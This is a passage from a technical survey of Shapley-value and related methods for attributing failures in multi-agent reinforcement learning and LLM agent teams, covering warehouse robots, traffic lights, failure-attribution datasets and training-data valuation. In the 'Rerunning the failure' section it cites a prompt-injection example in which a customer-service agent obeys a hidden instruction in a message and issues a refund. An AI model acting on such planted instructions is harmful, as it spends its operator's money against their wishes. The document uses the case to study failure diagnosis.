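Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited. Although the researchers ran each experiment ten times, their plots of the scores show only one training run per task. Uneven contributions could also result from slow learning rather than cause the low reward. One could test this by copying the strongest agent's policy to its weaker teammates after training and checking whether the team catches up.

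In other games, unequal scores are a sign of good play. In one StarCraft battle, the best strategy requires some soldiers to die early, after which they contribute nothing. The soldiers' scores separated into groups when the team was trained with MAPPO, as this strategy implies, but the team trained with MAA2C had not learned to treat those soldiers differently. A developer looking for low scores could therefore flag soldiers that were playing correctly.

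### Two useful robots that look idle

If one step in the warehouse lasts an hour and a no-op keeps a robot off the floor, Agent Importance gives A and B a credit of 0 and C a credit of −4, the same as removing one robot at a time. A developer who switched off every robot with a score of zero would be left with C, which delivers nothing. Removing A and B together reveals the mistake, because the team loses all six of its parcels. Testing every pair takes 190 removals in a team of 20 and still misses groups of three robots that can replace one another.

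Short steps make the score wrong in a different way. Suppose each step lasts one second, and A and B each deliver three parcels over the hour. If A pauses for the second in which it would have put down a parcel, the reward for that second disappears, even though the parcel would arrive a second later. A and B therefore each get credit for three parcels. C blocks the aisle whether it drives or stands still for a second, so its score is 0 and the harm it does goes undetected.

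Agent Importance can also give too much credit. Suppose two foragers must work together to collect an item. If either one pauses, they don't collect it. Both therefore get full credit for the item, so their scores add up to twice the reward. The Shapley value would give each half.

### Suspicious values and how to check them

Most of these problems also affect Shapley values in some form. Four patterns deserve a closer look, and each can have an innocent explanation:

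| Pattern | Possible fault | Other explanations | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | The agent is idle | Its gains and losses cancel, or its skill is rarely needed | Inspect the individual differences, then create the rare situation |
| Negative | The agent obstructs its teammates | The stand-in happens to help, or there were too few draws | Add draws, try a second stand-in and remove the agent from the full team |
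| Erratic | The agent fails intermittently | Sampling noise, or a role that depends on the situation | Repeat the calculation from one state, then compare different states |
| Suddenly falling | The agent's policy has deteriorated | A teammate has taken over, or the task is nearly finished | Put the agent's earlier policy into the current team |

When a robot's Shapley value is near zero, the developer can look at the individual differences already computed during sampling to help tell whether the robot is idle. A robot that raises the parcel count by four in half of the coalitions and lowers it by four in the other half has a value of zero, but its differences have a standard deviation of 4. An idle robot's differences should all be close to zero if both rollouts in each pair use the same random seed. The differences cannot reveal a rarely needed skill if no sampled episode requires it.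 For example, a robot that cleans up spills contributes nothing in a thousand episodes without a spill, so the developer has to cause a spill to measure the robot's contribution.

Chance alone will make some estimates negative. C's differences in the warehouse have a standard deviation of 1.89, so after 100 draws its estimated value of −2.67 has a standard error of 0.19 and is far below zero. With the same spread, an estimate of −0.3 would be only 1.6 standard errors below zero and might well be due to chance. This happens more often as a developer checks more agents. Among 100 agents that add nothing, about two would have estimates more than two standard errors below zero by chance.

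If C's value stays negative with more draws and a different stand-in, the developer still has to find out whether the cause is C's policy or its situation. Giving C a copy of A's policy would help to show which. If C still blocked the aisle, the cause might be its size or its inability to lift parcels, and more training would not help.

An agent's Shapley value can fall suddenly even if the agent has not changed. Suppose agent A delivers ten parcels alone, so its value is 10. When agent B joins, the two still deliver ten, and A's value drops to 5 although it could still deliver all ten alone. Restoring A's earlier policy would not raise its value again, so the developer would look for the cause in the rest of the team or in the environment. If restoring the policy did raise the value, the likely cause would be A's later training.

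### Comparing an agent with its best alternative

A Shapley value compares an agent with a stand-in, so it can't tell a developer whether the agent could have done better. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare agents with the best policies available to them. For a coalition $S$, the payoff is the improvement its members could achieve if they switched to their best joint policy while everyone else stayed the same:

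$$\Delta_S = \max_{\pi_S} J(\pi_S, \pi^b_{-S}) - J(\pi^b).$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $\pi^b$ is the team's current policy, and $\pi^b_{-S}$ is the current policy of the agents outside $S$. Putting $\Delta_S$ into the Shapley formula gives each agent's blame, and the blame across all agents adds up to the difference between the team's best possible return and its actual return.

Suppose C's best policy is to wait outside the aisle, and ten parcels is the most the team can deliver. Every coalition that contains C could then gain four parcels and the others could gain none, so C gets a blame of 4, and A and B get none. A soldier whose early death helps the team would also get no blame, despite its low contribution.

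The paper also gives an example where testing one agent at a time can miss a fault. Four agents each choose an upper or a lower path at every step, and all always choose the upper one. The team gains a point if at least $m$ agents take the lower path and loses a point otherwise. With $m = 2$, no agent can improve the result alone, so a test that changes one policy at a time assigns no blame, even though the team loses a point at every step. With $m = 1$, the same test assigns each agent the entire loss. The Shapley value divides the loss equally in both cases.

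Finding the best policy for every coalition takes a lot of computation, much like retraining a team without some of its members. Blame is also a poor guide to whether an agent has improved. In another experiment, one agent could overrule a second agent's moves. The first agent's Shapley blame was not lowest when it played as well as it could, given how the second agent behaved. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy efficiency, symmetry and a version of nullity without sometimes raising an agent's blame when its policy gets better. A developer choosing between two versions of an agent should therefore compare the team's returns with each version.

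### Planted faults among traffic lights

Testing how often a detector finds faulty agents and how often it raises false alarms requires knowing which agents are faulty. The experiments with predators of different speeds and foragers of different levels come close to such a test, but neither study set a threshold for raising an alarm.

*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) reports a full detection test, but its detector does not use Shapley values. The agents are traffic lights in a simulated city, on grids of 25 and 100 junctions. After training, 10%, 20% or 30% of the lights develop one of four faults: they read the queues of cars the wrong way round, receive noisy readings, always show the same signal, or coordinate with other faulty lights on one signal.

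The combined detector compares lights by the actions they take in different situations and by statistics about their communication with their neighbours, and looks for outliers. Murimi compared it with a check for unusual sensor readings, a ranking by lowest reward and random guessing. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen faulty light as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing has an AUC of about 0.5. The first four rows are for 100 lights.

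| Fault | Combined detector | Unusual readings | Lowest reward | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted readings | 0.571 | 0.628 | 0.500 | 0.497 |
| Noisy readings | 0.541 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.497 |
| Fixed signal | 0.905 | 0.705 | 0.500 | 0.497 |
| Coordinated signal | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.497 |
| Average, 100 lights | 0.727 | 0.663 | 0.500 | 0.497 |
| Average, 25 lights | 0.581 | 0.462 | 0.500 | 0.523 |

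On the large grid, the combined detector was good at finding lights that behaved oddly, but the simpler check did better when the fault was in the readings. Ranking by reward scored exactly 0.500 for every fault on both grids, as would be expected if all the lights received the same reward and so tied.

A detector can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms. With 25 lights, 10% of them coordinating, a version of the detector that used only behaviour reached an AUC of 0.917 but an F1 score of 0.48. The detector always flags as many lights as are faulty, so F1 equals the share of flagged lights that are faulty, and about half of the flagged lights were healthy. With 100 lights, the combined detector's F1 was 0.78 for the same fault. It found about eight of the ten faulty lights and wrongly flagged about two of the 90 healthy ones.

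These figures also depend on giving the detector the number of faulty lights, which a traffic authority would not know. Murimi leaves the choice of a threshold to future work. Cutting off communication with the flagged lights did not reliably improve traffic, and in one condition with noisy readings it made traffic significantly worse.

Odd behaviour isn't always harmful, and harmful behaviour doesn't always look odd. A traffic light stuck on one signal at an empty junction does no harm, while a light that behaves like its neighbours may cause a jam because its junction is different. Shapley values measure the harm but take much more computation than the anomaly detector, which can work from recordings. With two rollouts per draw, a thousand draws for each of 100 lights would take 200,000 rollouts. A developer could compute Shapley values for only the ten lights the detector finds most unusual,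 which would take 20,000 rollouts but miss harmful lights that look normal.

### Which language model failed, and when

When a team of language models fails at a task, it usually leaves a log of everything its members did. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) tests whether another language model, called a judge, can find the cause of the failure from this log. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs in which human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step at which correcting the error would have made the run succeed.

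The best judging method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, but the highest accuracy for finding the right step was only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier because an agent can act many times in one log, so a judge may pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy falls as logs get longer.

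Newer models are better at finding the step. *DeFA* (2026) tested three models that read the same logs one step at a time. They identified the right agent in 41% to 47% of cases and the exact step in 22% to 27%. In about 60% of cases, their answer was within three steps of the right one, which can still save a developer a lot of reading. *AgenTracer* instead trains a small judge model on failures created by replaying runs and planting errors. On Who&When, this judge outperformed much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18%.

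*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) points out that Who&When is a small dataset with little variety in its agents and tasks. Its decisive errors also tend to come early, so a judge could gain accuracy just by favouring early steps. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several steps can often be plausible causes of the same failure, so some failures have no single right answer.

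Planting errors allows much larger datasets. *Who&When Pro* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,326 failed runs. Its pipeline replays a successful run up to a chosen step and plants an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), the pipeline keeps only the runs that fail because of the planted error. The error therefore mattered in each of these runs, but it may also be recognisable for reasons unrelated to its effect.

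Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found this problem. They trained a simple classifier on the words of single steps, so it could not compare one step with another. In 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, it found the planted error every time. Three language models that read the whole run, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, scored between 56% and 59%. Each run has 30 steps, so random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. In a second agent system, the classifier found 95.2% of the errors.

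In the text games, planting the error had removed the agent's written reasoning from all later steps, so choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error in 99.7% of runs. Small models trained on these labels scored almost 100%, but they lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. A developer who trusted the near-perfect scores would have chosen a judge that fails on ordinary logs.

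The difference between planted and natural errors is clear in the AFTraj dataset, whose official test set has 108 planted failures and 55 natural ones. The table gives the percentage of failures in which each method found the first faulty turn.

| Failures | Classifier that reads one turn | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 65.7 | 48.1 | 63.9 |
| Natural | 20.0 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
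| All | 50.3 | 50.3 | 60.7 |

The classifier and GPT-4.1 tie overall only because the test set contains about twice as many planted failures as natural ones. Always choosing the fourth turn would be right in 25.8% of all cases. The kind of task may explain part of the gap, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural ones came from other work.

A lenient score can hide false alarms. In Aegis, a third dataset, the judge has to name all the faulty agents in a conversation. A judge that blames every agent scores 49.2% on a version of F1, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But that judge names exactly the right set of agents in only 1.5% of cases, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

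The traffic-light experiment has a similar weakness. A light that always shows the same signal is easy to recognise from its actions alone, so a high detection rate for this fault is weak evidence that the method can detect faults that develop during training.

### Rerunning the failure

A developer who can rerun the team doesn't have to rely on a judge's reading of the log. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund is the harmful action, but the mistake was the earlier decision to pay.

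Shah's method keeps all steps before a chosen one as recorded, then repeatedly lets the same model choose that step again and runs the task to the end. If failures become rarer, the step may have mattered. But all later steps are rerun too, so even a harmless early step can seem important because the agent gets another chance to avoid the real mistake. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, since choosing again after that step no longer prevents the failure.

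This rule can miss one of two steps that jointly cause a failure. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the agent chooses again. Repeating a failed run from the first step lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.09, and repeating it from the second lowers it to 0.3. The rule identifies only the second step as a cause, although a better choice at either step would have prevented the failure. Adding the two reductions does not solve the problem, because 0.91 and 0.7 sum to 1.61, which is more than the failure probability of 1 they are supposed to explain.

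Shapley values work well in this case. The steps are the players, and a coalition's payoff is the probability of failure when its steps stay as recorded and the agent chooses all the others again. The first step raises this probability from 0.09 to 0.3 if it joins the coalition before the second step, and from 0.3 to 1 if it joins after it. Its Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.21 and 0.7, which is 0.455. The second step has the same value. Shah tested the method on a small artificial model with these probabilities and a third, irrelevant step, and the estimated Shapley values were 0.44, 0.45 and approximately 0.

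In *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ma and colleagues (2025) use Shapley values to help find the agent responsible for a failure. They estimate each agent's importance to the team and combine this estimate with a graph of causes inferred from the logs. They then check whether changing an agent's behaviour would have prevented the failure. This last step is essential because an agent can be important to a team without being at fault.

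Shah's tests show that the calculation recovers a known cause, but they don't measure how often it finds the right step in real failures. Rerunning also requires safe substitutes for the agents' tools, since a developer can't issue the same refund hundreds of times. Shah uses simulated tools in the demonstrations and leaves open how to handle real tools with lasting effects.

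## Finding faulty training data

An idle or obstructive agent may have learned its behaviour from faulty data, such as sensor records of deliveries that never took place. Shapley values for agents cannot identify the faulty data because they are calculated from the finished policies. Heuillet and colleagues note that their Shapley values cannot show what a particular episode contributed to learning. Data valuation measures such contributions by treating pieces of training data as the players.

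### Batches of experience as players

*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) developed Data Shapley for models that learn from labelled examples. The players are pieces of training data, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the performance of a model trained only on the data in $S$. In reinforcement learning, a player could be a single record (a state, an action, the reward and the next state), a whole episode or one agent's batch of experience. The payoff could be the return of a policy trained on $S$. Unlike a missing agent, missing data needs no replacement, because the learning algorithm can train on the remaining data.

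The players in the three-robot example can also be batches of training data. A and B are good batches that contain the same information, and C comes from a robot with a broken reward sensor. A policy delivers ten parcels after training on A, B or both, none after training on C alone, and six when C is mixed with good data. These payoffs are the same as before, so the Shapley values are again 4.33 for A and B and −2.67 for C. The corrupted batch stands out because its value is negative, and the two duplicate batches split their credit equally.

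A simpler method, leave-one-out, retrains without one batch at a time. It also finds the fault here, but fails when two batches share it. Suppose batch D has the same fault as C and does no further harm when C is present. Removing any one of the four batches leaves the policy at six parcels, so all four score 0. The Shapley values are 4 each for A and B and −1 each for C and D.

Ghorbani and Zou tested Data Shapley on three datasets that contained mislabelled examples, inspecting the examples with the lowest values first. This method found the wrong labels with the fewest inspections. Leave-one-out did about as poorly as random inspection for two of the three models. They also added noise to 10% of 1,000 photographs of dogs and fish. As the noise increased, the average value of the noisy images fell relative to that of the clean ones.

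Correct data can also have a negative value. When Ghorbani and Zou treated 22 British health centres as the players, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham the patients with and without a diagnosis did not differ significantly in age. Similarly, a batch from a warehouse with a different floor plan could have a negative value even if every record were correct.

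### Avoiding thousands of training runs

Each payoff in Data Shapley takes a complete training run. Adding 1,000 records one by one in one random order takes 1,000 runs, and a good estimate needs many orders. Ghorbani and Zou stop early in each order, once the score is close to that of the full dataset, and give the remaining records no credit for that order. Grouping the records into a few batches saves much more computation but can't show which record in a batch is faulty.

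*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduces In-Run Data Shapley, which does not require any retraining. The method treats each update of the model as a separate game. The payoff of a set of records is how much the update would reduce error on separate validation data if only those records contributed to it. Because Shapley values are linear, a record's values from all the updates add up to its value for the whole run.

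For a small update, the value of record $z$ at step $t$ is approximately

$$\phi_z^{(t)} \approx \eta_t\; g_t(z) \cdot g_t(\text{val}),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size, $g_t(z)$ is the gradient of the error on record $z$, and $g_t(\text{val})$ is the gradient of the error on a validation example. A gradient describes how the error changes with the model's parameters, here at their values just before the update. The value is positive when an update that reduces the error on $z$ also reduces the error on the validation example.

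In this approximation, a record adds the same amount to every coalition, so averaging over coalitions has no effect and each duplicate gets full credit. The formula matches an older gradient score called TracIn. A more precise version adds a term for interactions between records, which lowers the value of a record that has many near copies. This version takes about twice as long as ordinary training, while the simple version adds almost no time.

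Wang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a small language model. About 16% of the training texts had negative values under the more precise version of the method, and removing such texts let a new model reach a given error with about 25% fewer updates. But the method starts from the parameters of the actual run, so its values don't predict what a model would have learned if a record had been left out from the start. It also requires validation data before training starts. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) notes that the method was designed for plain gradient descent and does not directly apply to Adam, a more common way to update neural networks.

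### When the policy collects its own data

With a fixed log of experience, every subset is a possible training set, so $v(S)$ has a clear meaning. But an agent that learns online collects data with its current policy, so removing a record changes the policy and therefore the records that follow.

Suppose a robot finds a shortcut by chance in episode 50 and uses it in hundreds of later episodes, so that it delivers ten parcels instead of six. If a developer deletes episode 50 and retrains on the rest of the log, the later episodes still teach the shortcut, and the robot still delivers ten. If the robot instead resumes learning after episode 49 without that discovery, it may never find the shortcut and could deliver only six. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) makes the general point that these two counterfactuals give the same result when the data is fixed, but different results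 when a learner shapes its own future data.

Another difficulty is that Shapley values require a payoff for every subset of episodes. One subset contains episode 400, in which the robot takes the shortcut, but none of the episodes that taught the robot to take it. This subset is a valid log, but online learning could not have produced it. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing players that exist before training starts, such as the robots' sensors or the sites where they collect data. The payoff $v(S)$ is then the result of a full training run in which only the sources in $S$ supply data.

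Accurate records can also become misleading, because many algorithms keep them in a replay buffer and reuse them long after the policy has changed. A record may correctly show that waiting at a handover point led to a delivery, but that worked only because a teammate used to come there, and the teammate may now take another route. Giving more weight to records that resemble current behaviour can reduce this problem, but a record's value still depends on when the learner uses it.

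In a team, one agent's errors also enter its teammates' data. If robot C blocks the aisle during training, A's records will show that the aisle is slow. A policy trained on those records may avoid the aisle even after C is repaired, so A's batch could get a low value because of C's fault. An error in the shared reward spreads further because it appears in every robot's records.

### Experiments with fixed logs

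In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) studied a simulated car that learns a table of expected returns for each action in each situation. They logged every update to the table and replayed the log in three ways: unchanged, with the bad experiences removed, and with only their penalties removed. Bad experiences include collisions, leaving the road and driving too close to a pedestrian. The results table gives the number of test drives, out of 40, in which the car reached its goal.

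| Training stage | Full log | Bad experiences removed | Only penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop of roads | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Accident records are valid training data, and deleting them to clean the log would ruin the policy. Keeping the records but removing their penalties resembles a failure of the sensor that detects accidents. In the first two stages, the resulting false rewards did much more damage than missing records.

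Irfan and colleagues also looked for the smallest group of bad experiences behind a particular decision. For 46 of 47 decisions, removing a group or its penalties made the car choose the same action as the failing policy, and in about half the cases a single experience was enough. In one example, the car braked and steered left because going straight in episode 435 had taken it off the road. Replaying the fixed log is exact, but it doesn't show how the car would have explored without those experiences. The method removes groups directly and does not compute Shapley values.

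*'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues, 2024) repeated an earlier study that grouped recorded episodes into clusters and retrained an agent with one cluster left out at a time. In a small grid world, the full dataset gave the highest expected return, 0.307, and removing the most important cluster lowered it to 0.287. In the video game Q*Bert, removing one cluster raised the expected return. The researchers treat this as evidence against the claim that more data helps, but a harmful cluster would also explain it. Testing that explanation would require measuring the new policy's actual score, since the expected return is a learned estimate.

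In *Action Shapley*, Ghosh and Dutta (2026) compute Shapley values for 5 to 15 recordings of computer systems, each a day long and made under different settings. Each recording is a player. A coalition of recordings trains a model of the system, an agent learns inside that model, and the agent's total reward is the payoff. The calculation starts with the largest coalitions and stops at the size where training begins to fail. Ghosh and Dutta report that this saves up to 99.9% of the computation, but in the case with that saving, which has 15 recordings and a cut-off of five, the procedure as described skips only 1,941 of the 32,768 coalitions, or about 6%. Because the calculation leaves out small coalitions, the results are not exact Shapley values.

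In *Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) valued 50 recorded episodes of a simple control task, then trained policies on selected episodes. In the table, returns closer to zero are better.

| Episodes used for training | Final return |
|---|---|
| All 50 | −16,412 |
| All except the 20% with the lowest Shapley values | −222,496 |
| All except the 20% with the lowest leave-one-out scores | −49,236 |
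| All except a random 20% | about −37,000 |
| The 30% with the highest Shapley values | −78,169 |
| A random 30% | −58,840 |
| The 30% with the lowest Shapley values | about −200,000 |

Training on only the lowest-valued episodes produced a very poor policy, but training on the full dataset with most of those episodes removed produced one just as poor. Deleting episodes by value was much worse than deleting them at random. Li and colleagues attribute this to averaging over coalitions of all sizes, most of which are far smaller than the full dataset. Their shortcut may also have contributed, because 80% of the payoffs came from a single update instead of the full 50.

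They also found that an episode's value depends on the learning algorithm. Episodes that explored the system's behaviour more evenly tended to have lower values under the basic algorithm, with a correlation of −0.38. After the researchers rescaled the inputs to stabilise learning, the correlation was +0.29. A low value can therefore mean that sound data are poorly matched to the algorithm.

### Experiments during learning

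*Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates, without retraining, the effect of removing experience from a replay buffer. The method divides the buffer into groups of 5,000 records and trains a different random half of the network on each group. The other half approximates a network that never saw that group. For a simulated humanoid robot, this took about one day, compared with an estimated 462 days for leave-one-out.

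In the two worst of ten training runs for a hopping robot, switching off the most harmful group of records raised the average return from about 1,000 to over 3,000. Some harmful records showed the robot stumbling or falling. But the method picks the best of many partial networks, and one of them might outperform the full network by chance even if no group were harmful. Retraining without the chosen group would test this.

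Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the feedback between policy and data by examining one training round at a time. They use PPO, an algorithm that alternates between collecting a fresh buffer of records and updating the policy on it, so the buffer is fixed within each round. Each record gets a gradient score from a formula similar to the simple one above, with an estimate of the policy's return in place of the validation error. Hu and colleagues do not present these scores as Shapley values, and they acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning.

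The most harmful records tended to have inaccurate advantage estimates. An advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, for example, some poor moves had high positive estimates. The states and rewards in such records can be correct while the learned estimate is wrong, in which case improving the estimate would help more than repairing a sensor.

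Filtering out harmful records in every round let agents match standard training with 20% to 67% fewer rounds, while random filtering made learning worse. These results are for the best of several filter strengths, so a developer choosing the strength in advance may gain less. The method compares each record with the whole buffer, so it can detect a minority of misleading records. But if a broken sensor corrupts most of the rewards, the correct records may look harmful.

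In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) follow a record's influence over several rounds, separating its effect on later updates from its effect on which data the policy collects next. In a moon-landing simulation, some records that looked harmful within one round proved helpful later. Filtering over windows of up to five rounds matched standard training with an average of 42.8% fewer rollouts.

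Liu and colleagues checked their estimates by removing sets of records and retraining with newly collected data. Predicted and actual effects had correlations of 0.19 and 0.22 in two robot tasks, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a single-round gradient score. Even the higher correlations are a weak basis for blaming individual records. Ignoring the effect on future data barely changed the correlations, but the test covered only two rounds, and the method assumes that removing a record changes the policy only slightly. A discovery like the shortcut could have a large effect that takes many rounds to appear.

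### The missing test for teams

None of these reinforcement learning experiments plants corrupted rewards or transitions and measures how reliably Shapley values find them. None uses Shapley values to trace faulty data in a team of learning agents, and no other published study appears to do so. The closest evidence comes from Ghorbani and Zou's planted errors in labelled data and from the removed penalties in Irfan and colleagues' driving logs. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports detecting biased human judgements in the data used to train reward models, but it uses gradient-based estimates of each judgement's influence rather than Shapley values.

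A small test could use three identical robots that share one policy, with each robot supplying a batch of logged experience. Researchers could corrupt the rewards in one batch and train the policy separately on each of the seven non-empty combinations of batches. Five training runs per combination would require only 35 runs. Repeating the experiment with clean data would show how low a sound batch can score by chance, and corrupting two batches in the same way would test the case that leave-one-out misses.

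## Extending SHAP to an agent's behaviour, returns and predictions

A developer who has traced missing deliveries to robot C may still not know what C reacts to when it drives into the aisle. To find out, the developer can treat C's observations as the players, as SHAP does with the inputs of a prediction model. In *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020) surveyed existing methods for explaining agents and found that most suited only a particular task or algorithm. They hoped Shapley values could lead to a more general method, writing that it "may be possible" to extend them to many environments and models, as SHAP had done for classifiers and regressors. They did not propose a payoff function for this.

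Other researchers ran the SHAP package on trained agents, such as those that control traffic signals or plan routes for drones. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, objected that nobody had worked out what the resulting numbers mean for an agent. Unlike a prediction model's output, an agent's output is an action that changes which states and rewards come next. "Explaining the agent" can therefore mean explaining why it turned left, what its observations contribute to the reward it earns, or why a value function estimates a certain return. Beechey and colleagues call these behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), has a separate payoff function for each.

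### A policy with missing inputs

Every coalition of features except the full one leaves some features hidden, and a trained policy has no defined behaviour when features are missing. One remedy is to train a new policy for every subset of features. Some of these policies may never converge, because the agent sees too little of the state. They may also behave quite differently from the original. If C drives into the aisle because its training went badly, a newly trained policy might avoid the aisle, and the mistake the developer wanted to explain would disappear.

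Another remedy is to replace a hidden feature with a fixed value such as zero. An agent that was not trained with this placeholder may treat it as a real reading, for example by responding to a distance of zero as an imminent collision. Training the agent with randomly masked features would teach it to recognise the placeholder, but this changes the agent. Beechey and colleagues point out that a 2022 method of this kind limited the number of masked features to keep learning stable. It therefore left out small coalitions, which count as much as large ones in the Shapley formula.

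SVERL keeps the original policy and averages its behaviour over all the states that fit the known features. For a state $s$, an action $a$ and a set $C$ of known features, the agent's behaviour is

$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,a) \,\big|\, S_C = s_C\big],$$

where $s_C$ stands for the known values and $S$ is a random state, drawn according to how often the agent visits each state under its normal policy. Suppose only the battery reading is known and it shows 40%. If the robot turns left in three quarters of its visits to states with that reading, $\pi_C$ turns left with probability 0.75. Of all policies that use only the features in $C$, this one has the smallest mean squared difference from the original action probabilities.

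The average has to be over probabilities because actions often can't be averaged. If 1 means left, 2 means forward and 3 means right, the average of left and right is forward. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a motor, SVERL averages the policy's mean action instead. Averaging probabilities can also give some probability to an action that is impossible in state $s$, such as marking an occupied square in a board game. The probabilities of the possible actions then need rescaling to sum to 1.

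### Three payoff functions

For behaviour, the payoff is the probability of the action in question when the agent knows only the features in $C$:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}(C) = \pi_C(a \mid s).$$

For outcomes, the payoff is the expected return from $s$ when the agent has to act on partial information there:

$$v_{\text{outcome}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_C}\big[G_t \,\big|\, S_t = s\big].$$

The policy $\mu_C$ follows $\pi_C$ whenever the agent is in state $s$ and the original policy $\pi$ in all other states. Any change in the return therefore comes from decisions made in $s$. Calculating this payoff requires rollouts with $\mu_C$ or another way to estimate its return.

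For predictions, the payoff is the best estimate of the return that the known features allow:

$$v_{\text{prediction}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V^\pi(S) \,\big|\, S_C = s_C\big],$$

where $\hat V^\pi(s)$ is an estimate of the return from state $s$ under the original policy. The estimate may come from the agent or from an outside observer. Hiding a feature makes this estimate less informed, but the agent it refers to still sees everything and acts normally.

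### A vehicle that follows road signs

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the three payoffs with a self-driving vehicle that passes two junctions, each with a sign showing an arrow and the distance to the destination. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, so the state is (R, 10). The vehicle turns right and reaches the second sign, which points left and shows 2 miles, so the state is (L, 2). It turns left and arrives. Each action gives a reward of −1 and arriving adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. A left turn at the first junction would lead to the destination by an equally short route. A right turn at the second would take the vehicle off the map and end the trip with a return of −1.

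The direction and the distance are the players. Because the vehicle makes half of its decisions at each junction, it turns right with probability 0.5 if it knows neither feature. Either feature alone is enough to identify the junction.

| State and payoff | Neither known | Direction only | Distance only | Both known | Shapley value of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (R, 10), probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
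| (R, 10), return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| (R, 10), predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 |
| (L, 2), probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| (L, 2), return | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.5 |
| (L, 2), predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, whichever feature is added first raises the probability of a right turn by 0.5 and the other has no further effect, so each gets 0.25. Neither contributes to the return, because both turns lead to the destination equally fast. For the prediction, each gets −0.25. Without either feature, the best estimate is 8.5, the average of 8 and 9, and a sign that shows 10 miles lowers it to 8. The arrow doesn't show distance, but it gets the same value because this vehicle sees a right arrow only when it is far from its destination.

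A wrong turn matters at the second junction because it takes the vehicle off the map. A vehicle that knows neither feature turns the wrong way half the time, so its expected return is 4, the average of 9 and −1. The sign is therefore worth 5 in total, or 2.5 for each feature.

These equal shares do not reveal that either feature alone is enough. Heuillet and colleagues urged in their survey that explanations of agents account for interactions between features, and the interaction index described earlier does so. For the right turn at the first junction, it is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0.5 = -0.5$. This is the negative of the pair's joint value of 0.5, so the two features are perfect substitutes, like robots A and B in the warehouse.

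### Why SHAP on a value function does not explain play

Several earlier studies applied SHAP to an agent's value function. This is a version of the prediction payoff, so it explains an estimate rather than the agent's behaviour. The two can be very different. For example, Beechey and colleagues considered an agent that plays noughts and crosses perfectly as X against a perfect opponent. These games always end in a draw, with a reward of 0, so the correct value of every position the agent reaches is 0.

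In the example position, the opponent has two squares in a line and the agent will lose unless it blocks the third. All nine squares have a prediction attribution of zero, because the best estimate is a draw whichever squares an observer can see. The outcome attributions are highest for the opponent's two squares, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block. A developer who used SHAP on the value function could conclude that the board doesn't influence the agent's play, even though overlooking one square could lose the game.

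The opposite error is also possible. In a small grid from the same paper, the best move is always north, so hiding the agent's coordinates changes neither its moves nor its return. But squares in the lower row are one step further from the goal, so the return from them is 8 instead of 9. Learning that the agent is in the lower row lowers the estimated return from 8.5 to 8, so the vertical coordinate gets a prediction value of −0.5 even though its outcome value is 0.

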